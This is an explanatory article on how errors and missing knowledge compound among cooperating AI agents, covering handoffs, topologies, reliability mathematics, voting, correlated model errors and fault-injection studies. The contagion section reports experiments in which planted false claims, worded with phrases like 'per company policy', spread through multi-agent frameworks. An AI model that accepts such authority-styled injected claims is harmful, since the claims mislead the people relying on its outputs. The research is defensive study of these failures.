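# How errors and gaps in expertise compound among cooperating AI agents

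## Agents, handoffs and gaps in knowledge

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, usually with tools such as web search or code execution. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents exchange messages or files while working on the same task. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Mistakes can compound at handoffs. For example, one agent may misread a figure in a document and pass it to a second agent, which uses it in a calculation without having seen the document. Missing expertise can also compound, because an answer that lacks a relevant fact often looks as complete as one that includes it.

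Sometimes a later agent instead notices that an input is wrong and corrects it. Whether a group of agents spreads mistakes or removes them depends a good deal on what the agents pass to each other and on whether the receiving agent has anything to check it against.

### How an agent works, and why people use several

A language model only produces text. Software around the model turns that text into actions, such as a search or a database query, and feeds the results back. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, call this software the scaffolding. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle down formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which begins with the task. The model reads the history and chooses an action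 *a*ₜ, the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the software adds both to the end of the history:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

An agent's knowledge comes from its model's training and from the text in its history. The history must fit in the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once), so the software cuts it when it gets too long. A document that only another agent has read is in neither the training nor the history.

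A single agent that does the whole job keeps everything in one history, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building on Claude, gives four reasons to divide the work anyway. A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for one piece of the job) can read dozens of files without filling the main agent's history. Several subagents can run at once. Each can have its own specialised instructions, and each can have only the tools it needs, so that an agent that reviews documents cannot alter them by accident. Reid and colleagues add that work is also divided because departments automate separately, and their agents then have to deal with one another. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up pay.

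OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, because splitting work among several agents too early adds prompts and approval steps without necessarily improving the result.

### Four arrangements

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Most systems use one of four topologies, or a mixture of them.

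Independent agents work separately, and a final step merges their outputs. An example in Google's Agent Development Kit, a software library, runs several researcher agents at the same time. One searches for advances in renewable energy and must return only a one- or two-sentence summary. The program collects the results when all the agents have finished. In the version Kim and colleagues define, the final step joins the outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so if two agents contradict each other, both statements remain in the result.

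In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed sequence, each using the output of earlier ones. Google's *Sequential template workflow agent* gives an example with three agents: a writer produces code from a specification, a reviewer comments on it, and a refactorer rewrites it in response to the comments. Newer versions of the library replace this template with more flexible graphs of steps, but a fixed sequence remains a standard pattern elsewhere. Reid and colleagues would class a predefined chain of model calls as a "workflow" and reserve the word "agent" for systems that choose their own course, though they note that errors cascade through workflows as well. Microsoft's guidance warns against using a sequence when early stages may produce poor output and nothing can stop later stages from processing it.

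An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a current example, magentic orchestration. The developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and some specialists. The manager writes a plan, assigns the work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan if the team stalls. In Microsoft's sample task, which is to compare the energy use of three AI models, the manager has a researcher find the figures and a coder do the arithmetic, then writes the answer itself. As Reid and colleagues point out, the specialists in such a system generally do not see the full task, so a manager that divides it badly impairs the whole team's work.

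In a peer mesh, agents message one another directly and no agent is in charge. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, gives agents from different makers a common message format. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* lists as a design principle that agents should be able to collaborate even without shared memory, tools or context. A2A specifies how agents communicate but not who directs them, so a group with an orchestrator can use it too. Pure meshes are less common than use of the term implies. Anthropic's experimental agent teams let members message one another by name, but every team has a lead that assigns tasks and gathers the findings. The "agentic mesh" that Talukdar (2025) recommends to large companies in *AI Agentic Mesh* also has orchestrating agents at the top. Kim and colleagues call a system with both an orchestrator and some direct messages between peers a hybrid.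 Their scheme has no separate class for pipelines.

Each arrangement has a different number of places where information can be lost. Four agents in a pipeline have three handoffs. Four specialists under an orchestrator have at least eight if each does one job, because each receives instructions and returns results. Four peers form six pairs, and either member of a pair may write to the other at any time.

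### What crosses a handoff

Agents usually hand each other a summary, a plan, a file or a message. Kim and colleagues describe this as compression, because the agents' shared context has to fit into messages and some of it is lost. Anthropic's guide details what is lost in one system. When the main agent starts an ordinary subagent, it passes on only the text of its request. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and, in most set-ups, a file of notes about the project. It does not get the main agent's conversation, tool results or instructions. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it again before a user reads it. This isolation keeps the main agent's history short, but it also excludes anything the subagent left out of its final message.

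Handoffs between agents tend to leave out the source material, the reasons for a conclusion, and the doubts about it. The loss of source material is the easiest to trace. Google's *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* describes a document pipeline in which a parser extracts text from a file, an extractor turns the text into structured data, and a summarizer writes a summary. The summarizer's instruction refers to the structured data, which omits any condition in the file that fits none of the extractor's fields. In Google's code pipeline, the reviewer's instruction also leaves out source material. It includes the code and a list of criteria but not the specification, so a reviewer working from that instruction alone can find bugs but can't tell if the writer has solved the wrong problem.

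Missing reasons and doubts are harder to notice. An agent may reject two readings of a contract before settling on a third, then pass on only the third, stated as fact. Reid and colleagues note that natural language conveys confidence and uncertainty poorly, and that models may fill in an ambiguous message with invented details.

Designers can choose to send more. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for a transfer in which a specialist takes over the conversation. By default, its software shows the new agent the entire conversation history, but a developer can add a filter that cuts it. *Multi Agent*, a page on the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a default that passes on the message history but removes system messages, which contain each agent's standing instructions, because another agent's instructions can confuse the new agent. Anthropic offers a "fork", a subagent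 that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Designers have less choice when agents work across companies, because A2A treats agents as opaque. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that these agents can collaborate without revealing their internal memory or logic. Even a complete history omits information that nobody wrote down or opened.

### A purchase handled by four agents

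An invented case makes the losses easier to follow. A company wants 40 pumps, and four agents in a pipeline handle the purchase. (The shape is realistic: Microsoft's *Sequential orchestration* has a law firm draw up contracts with four specialised agents in a row.)

| Agent | What it works from | What it passes on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Contract agent | The supplier's full contract | 40 pumps at €1,200 each, delivery in 30 days |
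| Price agent | The contract agent's summary | A total of €48,000 |
| Policy agent | The total, and the company's purchasing policy | Below the limit, no approval necessary |
| Order agent | The result of the policy check and the order details | The order, sent to the supplier |

The purchasing policy requires the finance director's approval for any purchase that commits the company to more than €50,000. An unusual clause in the contract requires a buyer of pumps to also buy filters for them for two years, at €90 per pump per year. That adds 40 × 90 × 2 = €7,200 and brings the commitment to €55,200. The order therefore needed the director's approval, but it was sent without it.

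The clause makes this purchase an exception, a case that the usual rule or procedure does not cover or covers badly. The usual procedure, multiplying the quantity by the unit price, gives the right commitment for almost every order the company places. The finance director's approval is a stop condition, a requirement that forbids an action until someone meets it. The run is a silent failure. It finished normally and returned a plausible result, and no agent reported a problem.

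The purchase also calls for cross-domain judgment, a decision that is right only if it weighs facts from two or more fields together. A lawyer would see nothing alarming in a clause about filters, and an accountant would see a modest extra cost. If the limit were €60,000, the clause would not affect the approval, and without the clause the order would be under the actual limit. Someone has to consider the clause, the price and the policy together. No agent in this pipeline can, because the contract agent doesn't have the limit and the policy agent doesn't have the clause.

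A different arrangement of agents would change where the facts could be combined. An orchestrator could combine them if the contract agent reported the clause, or if the orchestrator thought to ask about further obligations. In a peer mesh, the policy agent could ask the contract agent directly. Either way, some agent has to suspect that there is something to ask. Reid and colleagues count not realising what to ask for, or whom to ask, among the ordinary failures of coordination. If three independent agents reported on contract, price and policy, the merged report might contain both the clause and the limit, but no agent would be assigned to do the calculation.

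### Slips, missing knowledge and undelivered knowledge

A wrong result from a group of agents can come from any of three problems that need different remedies, but people often call them all "hallucination" or "miscommunication".

A random slip is an error on something the model usually gets right. A model's output is partly random, so the same agent may answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Suppose the price agent wrongly returns €4,800 once in fifty runs. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer will nearly always remove the mistake. Slips still matter in a long chain, because even a low error rate per step adds up.

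When a model never had the relevant knowledge, running it repeatedly may not expose the error. Suppose the purchasing policy stated the limit without defining what counts towards it, and the finance department counted tied purchases such as the filters purely by habit. No document available to the agents records that habit, and no model can have learned it in training. Fifty runs of the policy agent may then all give the same wrong answer. A model can also lack public facts that its training covered thinly. A different model may help with those, but a second copy of the same model probably will not. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs, so their agreement looks like confirmation when it only reflects a shared blind spot.

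In the first version of the purchase example, the contract agent had read the clause, but the clause never reached the policy agent. The solution is to give the policy agent the clause. Running the policy agent again would not help, because each run starts from the same incomplete input. A more capable model would not directly help either, although it might be more likely to request the missing information.

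Agents can receive a message and still misunderstand it or lack other information they need. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that the equipment is within technical limits but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand brings the substation down again. In another of their invented cases, an agent that forecasts sales tells two others to expect a surge in demand for old games consoles. Neither knows the other's plan, so one orders a large stock assuming current prices while the other raises the price by 250%.

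The three problems can look identical to the company, which sees only a purchase it did not approve. Some simple checks can tell them apart. If the error disappears in most repeated runs, it was a slip. If it persists, an investigator can add the relevant fact to the agent's input and see whether the answer changes, then search the trace (the stored record of messages, tool calls and outputs) for another agent that already had that fact. Real cases can combine these problems. For example, a contract agent that does not understand why a clause matters will tend to leave it out of the summary, so the next agent does not receive information it needs.

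### Uneven competence

Human colleagues manage similar problems partly by knowing one another's strengths, and they can infer some strengths from others. Someone good at physics is probably good at mathematics, and someone who can write a market analysis can surely read the charts in it. Reid and colleagues argue that such inferences fail for language models, whose capability they call "spiky". A model may solve expert programming problems but build a basic web page badly, or summarise market trends flawlessly but read graphs unreliably. Reid and colleagues attribute this to training, which gives a model different goals, data and pressures from those that shape a person, so abilities that develop together in people need not develop together in a model.

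The examples date from mid-2025, and later models may have closed those gaps. The argument still holds as long as models have weak spots that can't be predicted from their strength in similar tasks.

This makes it hard for a group of agents to decide what to check. An orchestrator that assigns work by job title, or a reviewer that looks hardest at the difficult steps, relies on a human sense of which steps are difficult. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a manufacturer whose forecasting agent handles seasonal trends and market indicators well but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. They suggest that a person would have questioned the number, whereas a model typically accepts it as a premise.

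They present the misreading as a weak spot in the model's capability. They also define spikiness as consistent strength and weakness by type of task, not variation between attempts at the same task. By that definition, a single misread chart is not enough to show a weak spot. Someone would have to test the agent on the same chart again, and on similar ones, to learn whether it consistently reads such charts badly or misread one of them once.

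## Mathematical models of errors in chains and networks

The simplest model of a chain, the product rule, multiplies the agents' accuracies. Under this rule, a pipeline of ten agents that are each right 95% of the time is right only about 60% of the time. Real pipelines can do much better or somewhat worse, depending on whether later agents correct earlier ones and whether the agents tend to fail on the same cases.

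### The product rule

If stage *i* of a pipeline succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of ten stages in a chain succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Engineers call this rule of multiplying the stages' success rates Lusser's law. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the law to ten AI agents in sequence, each 98% accurate, and gives their combined accuracy as 81.7%.

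The rule assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that no later stage corrects an earlier mistake, and that any single mistake ruins the final result.

Some mistakes are harmless. If the contract agent in the pump purchase had overlooked a €500 delivery charge instead of €7,200 of filters, the total would have been wrong, but the order would still have been under the €50,000 limit and the company could have sent it without approval. If half of all errors were harmless, a ten-stage pipeline with 95% accuracy at each stage would succeed 78% of the time.

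The independence assumption makes a bigger difference. A ten-stage pipeline succeeds 95% of the time if all its stages fail on the same 5% of cases, but only 50% of the time if each stage fails on a different 5%. The average accuracy of the stages therefore doesn't determine the pipeline's accuracy.

Average accuracy per stage also hides which cases fail. In a ten-stage pipeline, for example, nine orders in ten might be ordinary, with each stage handling 99% of those correctly but only 59% of the exceptions. The average per stage is still 95%. If errors are independent within each group, the pipeline gets about 81% of all orders right, much better than the 60% expected if every order had a 95% chance at each stage. But it gets 90% of the ordinary orders right and only about one exception in 200.

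### Repair and harm

To allow for correction, let *c*ₙ be the share of cases that are correct after stage *n*. The harm rate *h* is the chance that a stage spoils a correct input, and the repair rate *r* is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then

*c*ₙ₊₁ = *c*ₙ(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*ₙ)*r*

If *r* is zero, this reduces to the product rule. Otherwise, as stages are added, the share correct approaches *r*/(*r* + *h*), the level at which each stage spoils as many cases as it repairs. In the table, the first stage gets 95% of cases right and the harm rate is 5%.

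| After stage | Correct with no repair | Correct with a 30% repair rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% |

A modest repair rate therefore prevents most of the decay. It can also raise accuracy after a poor first stage. With the same rates, a pipeline whose first stage is right only half the time is right 85% of the time by stage ten.

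Review rarely improves work that is already mostly correct. If 95 of 100 inputs are correct, a reviewer can spoil 95 but fix only five. To raise the share correct, the fraction of wrong inputs it fixes must be more than 19 times the fraction of correct inputs it spoils. A reviewer that spoils 5% of correct inputs would therefore have to fix more than 95% of the wrong ones. Researchers can measure both rates by planting errors and watching what later agents do with them.

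The O'Reilly article proposes catching errors at the handoff between agents. It assumes, without measuring it, that a validation step catches 90% of failures before they reach the next agent. This raises each agent's reliability from 98% to 99.8% and that of a ten-agent pipeline from 81.7% to 98%. The article's main example is software that checks whether a message has the right fields, data types and ranges, and a total of €48,000 would pass all of those checks.

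A single repair rate also treats all errors as equally fixable. A later agent may well notice a misplaced decimal point, but it has almost no chance of restoring a contract clause it never received. For that kind of error, *r* is close to zero and the product rule applies.

### Voting

Running an agent several times and taking a vote is another way to correct errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample answers until one of them leads by *k* votes. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

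1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The formula follows from pairing each possible sequence of votes with its mirror image, in which every vote is switched. When *k* = 3, a sequence that ends with the right answer three votes ahead is paired with one that ends with the wrong answer three votes ahead. Because the margin is three votes in both, the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it gives the odds that the right answer wins.

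Voting raises the odds of a right answer to the power *k*, the required lead in votes. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.95, odds of 19 to 1 become 6,859 to 1, a success rate above 99.9%. At *p* = 0.40, odds of 2 to 3 become 8 to 27, and the success rate falls to about 23%. Requiring a larger lead lowers it further, to less than 2% at *k* = 10.

Meyerson and colleagues state the formula only for *p* above one half, and they treat a single competing wrong answer as the worst case. If the wrong answers all differ, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Voting fails when the wrong answers agree, so it removes random errors but reinforces shared gaps in knowledge. If the policy agent returned "no approval necessary" in 98 of 100 runs and asked about further obligations in the contract in the other two, a vote would almost always discard the two useful runs.

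Average accuracy can hide this damage. For example, an agent might be right on 98% of ordinary cases but only 40% of exceptions, which make up one case in twenty. Voting with *k* = 3 would raise its average accuracy from 95% to 96% but lower its accuracy on exceptions from 40% to 23%.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the IT company Cognizant, built their voting rule into a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

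MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER samples answers until one leads by three votes, then passes the winning positions to the next agent. It discards responses that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, MAKER made every move correctly.

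The voting formula shows why a lead of three was enough. Roughly one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, so a perfect run without voting was practically impossible. If errors were independent, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

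The errors were nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. When the researchers counted the long and badly formatted responses too, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent.

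The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so no agent had to decide what to do or notice that a rule did not apply. The only other information each agent needed was the disk positions and the previous move, so the handoff lost nothing important. Each step had one right answer, which let the software count votes by exact match, and the steps were about equally difficult. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between devising a plan and carrying it out, and their main result concerns only the second. Some business tasks, such as copying figures between forms, can meet these conditions, but deciding which clauses of a contract matter does not.

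### When different models make the same mistake

Combining models from different companies may not avoid shared gaps, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

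One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, so models that err often agree more than they would if they chose at random. Whatever makes the option tempting, the effect on a majority vote is equally harmful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, since a user would need to know in advance which model was best. With 17 models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that voting raised the score slightly, from 86.3% for the best model to 86.7%. But on 2.5% of the questions, a wrong majority outvoted the best model's correct answer.

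*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from persistent ones using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. On one data set, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. Averaging a model's repeated answers to a question can therefore remove random errors, but not the model's typical error on that question. Averaging 15 different models would have cut the typical error by a factor of almost four if the models had erred independently, but on this data set it did not reduce the error at all. Mistakes in the answer key could produce a similar pattern, but removing the 5.5% of questions that the researchers flagged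 as possible cases changed the average error only slightly.

Shared errors also weaken review. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading another model's answers overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between models that judge which of two responses is better. On the RewardBench benchmark, errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as errors of different Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. A less accurate model may therefore be useful as a second reviewer, if someone can settle the disagreements.

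In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an even higher average correlation, 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Correlations between pairs still don't show how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that any method that picks one model's answer from a group must fail when all the models are wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%,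 and a wrong answer key would also count as a shared failure.

Even when some model has the right answer, a system has to recognise it. On an easier mix of questions, Chen found that at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 92.3%. Four programs that predicted which model to use for each question closed almost none of that gap.

### Averaging out noise

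Some agents pass along a number, such as a budget or a stock level, and the size of the error matters. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, assume that each agent adds a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. In a chain, the variances add up, so the typical error after *t* steps is proportional to *σ*√*t*. Adding up the errors over all *T* steps gives a total proportional to *σT*³ᐟ². If *k* agents work on every step and the system averages their answers, *σ* falls to *σ*/√*k*. The model therefore predicts that

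total error of the chain / total error with averaging = √*k*

A test of this prediction used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to update three linked values 12 times according to fixed rules. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge, and the mesh used four agents that read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. With *k* = 4, the chain's predicted total error is twice that of the star or the mesh. Over 100 trials, it was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's.

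If the agents' errors correlate at *ρ*, the predicted ratio falls to √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)). The two results imply correlations of about 0.09 and 0.13, which are low, as one would expect if most of the errors were arithmetic slips. Parks and Alharthi put the upper bound at about 0.06, which doesn't match their formula. The correlation between leading models as judges is 0.42. At that level, four agents would reduce the error by a factor of only 1.33, and no number of agents could reduce it by a factor of more than 1.54.

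The experiment tests the theory only loosely. The star makes five model calls per step and the mesh eight, compared with one for the chain, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. Neither the judge nor the vote calculates an average. Parks and Alharthi also disturbed the input by 15 units, which shifted the final value by an average of 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. Averaging can't remove this kind of error when all four agents start from the same wrong number. The model also leaves out errors that always point in one direction. For example, however many price agents worked from a summary without the filters, they would all produce a total €7,200 too low.

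### Errors as contagion

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from epidemiology to describe how a false claim spreads. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. The transmission rate *β* is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round. The recovery rate *δ* is the chance that an agent with the claim drops it, for instance after checking a source. The model is

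*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that already have the claim and keep it. The second covers new adoptions, and its product over *j* is the chance that none of the agents whose messages *i* reads passes the claim on. An agent is more likely to adopt the claim if it reads more affected colleagues. At *β* = 0.37, the chance is 37% with one affected colleague and 84% with four.

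While few agents have the claim, it spreads if *βρ*(*A*) is greater than *δ*. The matrix *A* records which agents read which others, and *ρ*(*A*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. For five agents, *ρ*(*A*) is 4 if everyone reads everyone else and 2 in a star network.

Xie and colleagues estimated the rates by planting a random codeword in groups of five agents and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials per topology.

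| Topology | Transmission *β* | Recovery *δ* | Agents with the codeword at the end |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mesh had the lowest transmission per link, but it had so many links that the codeword still reached almost every agent. The recovery rates are less informative because agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the experiment measures copying more than belief. The close fits are also weaker evidence than they look, because each one adjusts two parameters to match four data points.

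The spreading condition is also unreliable for pipelines, so a designer can't use it to show that one is safe. In a one-way chain, messages never return to an earlier agent, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts no early growth, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They tested it in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five, every agent eventually adopted the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did, even though some of the systems had a reviewer. How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a star topology, an error that began with the supervisor always spread to the whole system, while one that began with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%.

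Contagion was much lower in a different test, in which the researchers inserted a plain false claim into the agents' messages. The claim rarely reached the final output, except in one framework on logic and calculation problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. When they added an official-sounding phrase such as "per company policy", the claim reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. Transmission therefore depends heavily on how a claim is worded and where it appears, and a single *β* for each topology does not account for either factor. An ordinary mistake resembles the plain claim in some ways, but it can also gain authority when a trusted agent repeats it.

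### A safeguard that checks each claim

To limit contagion, Xie and colleagues put a checking layer between the agents. It splits every message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims already confirmed. It lets through claims that the record supports and returns contradicted ones to the sender for rewriting. On the "speed" setting, claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go through with a warning label. The "balanced" setting checks such claims against outside evidence only when they come from influential agents, and the "strict" setting checks them every time.

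The table averages results over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. In the self-review runs, which served as a comparison, each agent checked its own output before sending it.

| Method | Final output free of the false claim | Output also usable | Tokens per successful run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
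| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The strict setting used almost three times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the speed setting but raised the success rate by only five percentage points. Some results were also below average. On LangGraph, for example, the speed setting kept out only 58% of the claims that came with official-sounding phrases.

When the researchers left the layer's checks on but stopped it from holding back or returning messages, only 3% of final outputs were free of the claim, about the same as with no safeguard. On LangGraph, the speed setting reduced the fitted rate *β* from 0.42 to 0.07, while *δ* fell from 0.08 to zero. These results suggest that the layer works by keeping false claims from reaching other agents. There is no sign that it helps agents recover once they have adopted one.

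The outside evidence came from a knowledge base the researchers built themselves. In a business, the strict setting's success would depend on a similarly reliable source for the claims that matter.

### Links that spread errors and links that correct them

The contagion model of Xie and colleagues includes the harm a link can do but not the benefit of a second opinion. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models both. In its main example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. But an early error multiplies if *qτk* is greater than 1, where *q* is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim it receives, *τ* is the expected exposure over each link, and *k* is the number of neighbours. With *τ*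 = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, agents with 16 to 24 neighbours reach 90% accuracy without early errors multiplying. If *q* is 2/3, the limit falls to 12 neighbours, which is too few for 90% accuracy.

This trade-off depends on how agents communicate. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, each extra link weakens the others, and the number of links no longer affects whether an early error multiplies. The benefit in the example also assumes that the neighbours answer independently. If their errors correlate as strongly as the measurements above suggest, 16 opinions would help only as much as a far smaller number of independent ones.

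Niu and colleagues ran a small test with six copies of the model grok-4.3. As the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five, the average number that adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed at one third. The prompt gave a reliability score for each source, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it does not show how readily agents accept one another's claims.

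Both contagion models describe how a false claim spreads after an agent states it, so neither covers the contract agent's omission of the clause about filters. The agent's summary was true, and a system that checks each claim against the contract would find nothing to block.

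## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

Researchers can study how an error spreads by planting one in a working system and tracking it from agent to agent. The results vary widely. In one chain of agents that wrote financial reports, 61% of the false figures planted at the start reached the final version. In another chain, which answered general-knowledge questions and had no planted errors, a measure of unsupported content fell by about a third. The general-knowledge agents could use what their models had learned in training, while most of the financial agents had only the previous agent's text.

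### Running the same task twice

Engineers call the method fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to tests that simulated hardware faults in a computer's processor and memory. Engineers later applied it to networks and to live online services, because many serious faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

To trace an error among AI agents, a researcher runs a task once normally and once with a planted error, keeping the models, instructions and arrangement of agents the same. Comparing every message in the two runs shows where the error went. In the pump purchase, for example, a researcher could change the unit price in the contract agent's summary from €1,200 to €1,020, then see whether the price agent returns €40,800 and whether any later agent objects. The final order alone would not show this, because an order at the right price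 could mean either that the price agent ignored the error or that it used the wrong price and the order agent corrected it.

Zhou and colleagues plant the error with software that alters a message after one agent sends it and before the next one reads it. In normal runs, messages pass through the same software unaltered, so the software itself can't cause a difference between normal and altered runs. They also check that the altered message arrived, because some runs stop before the error can take effect. Two runs can still differ by chance, so these experiments need many tasks, or settings that make a model's output less random.

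Fault injection shows what happens once an error exists, but not how often agents make such errors. In a related design, the researcher gives the agents questions with known answers, without planting an error, and marks each agent's answer as right or wrong. This shows where the agents' own mistakes begin and end.

### Repair and harm in ordinary runs

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, marked every stage of a three-agent pipeline in this way. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the question, and a critic reviews the executor's answer and gives the final one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight of the 27 possible combinations. They answered 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (formal logic) and AGIEval (school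 and entrance exams).

| Role | Model | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Executor | Claude | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Executor | GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Executor | Gemini | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Critic | GPT-4o | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Critic | Claude | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Critic | Gemini | 2.7% | 0.3% |

These percentages are shares of all the questions a model handled in that role, whereas the repair and harm rates in the previous section's recursion are shares of the wrong inputs and the correct inputs, respectively. Barrak describes the percentages as totals over all the experiments, but they match whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval.

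A model's repair figure depends heavily on which model came before it. On AGIEval, GPT-4o was wrong 40% of the time as planner, Claude 13% and Gemini 7%. Claude followed GPT-4o in one of its three combinations as executor, so it had many mistakes to fix. Gemini as executor followed only Claude and itself. By a rough estimate from Barrak's error rates for planners, Claude repaired about half of the wrong inputs it received, Gemini 14% and GPT-4o 8%. Claude is still well ahead, but Gemini's share is low partly because the mistakes that reached it were often its own, and it would probably have made many of them again.

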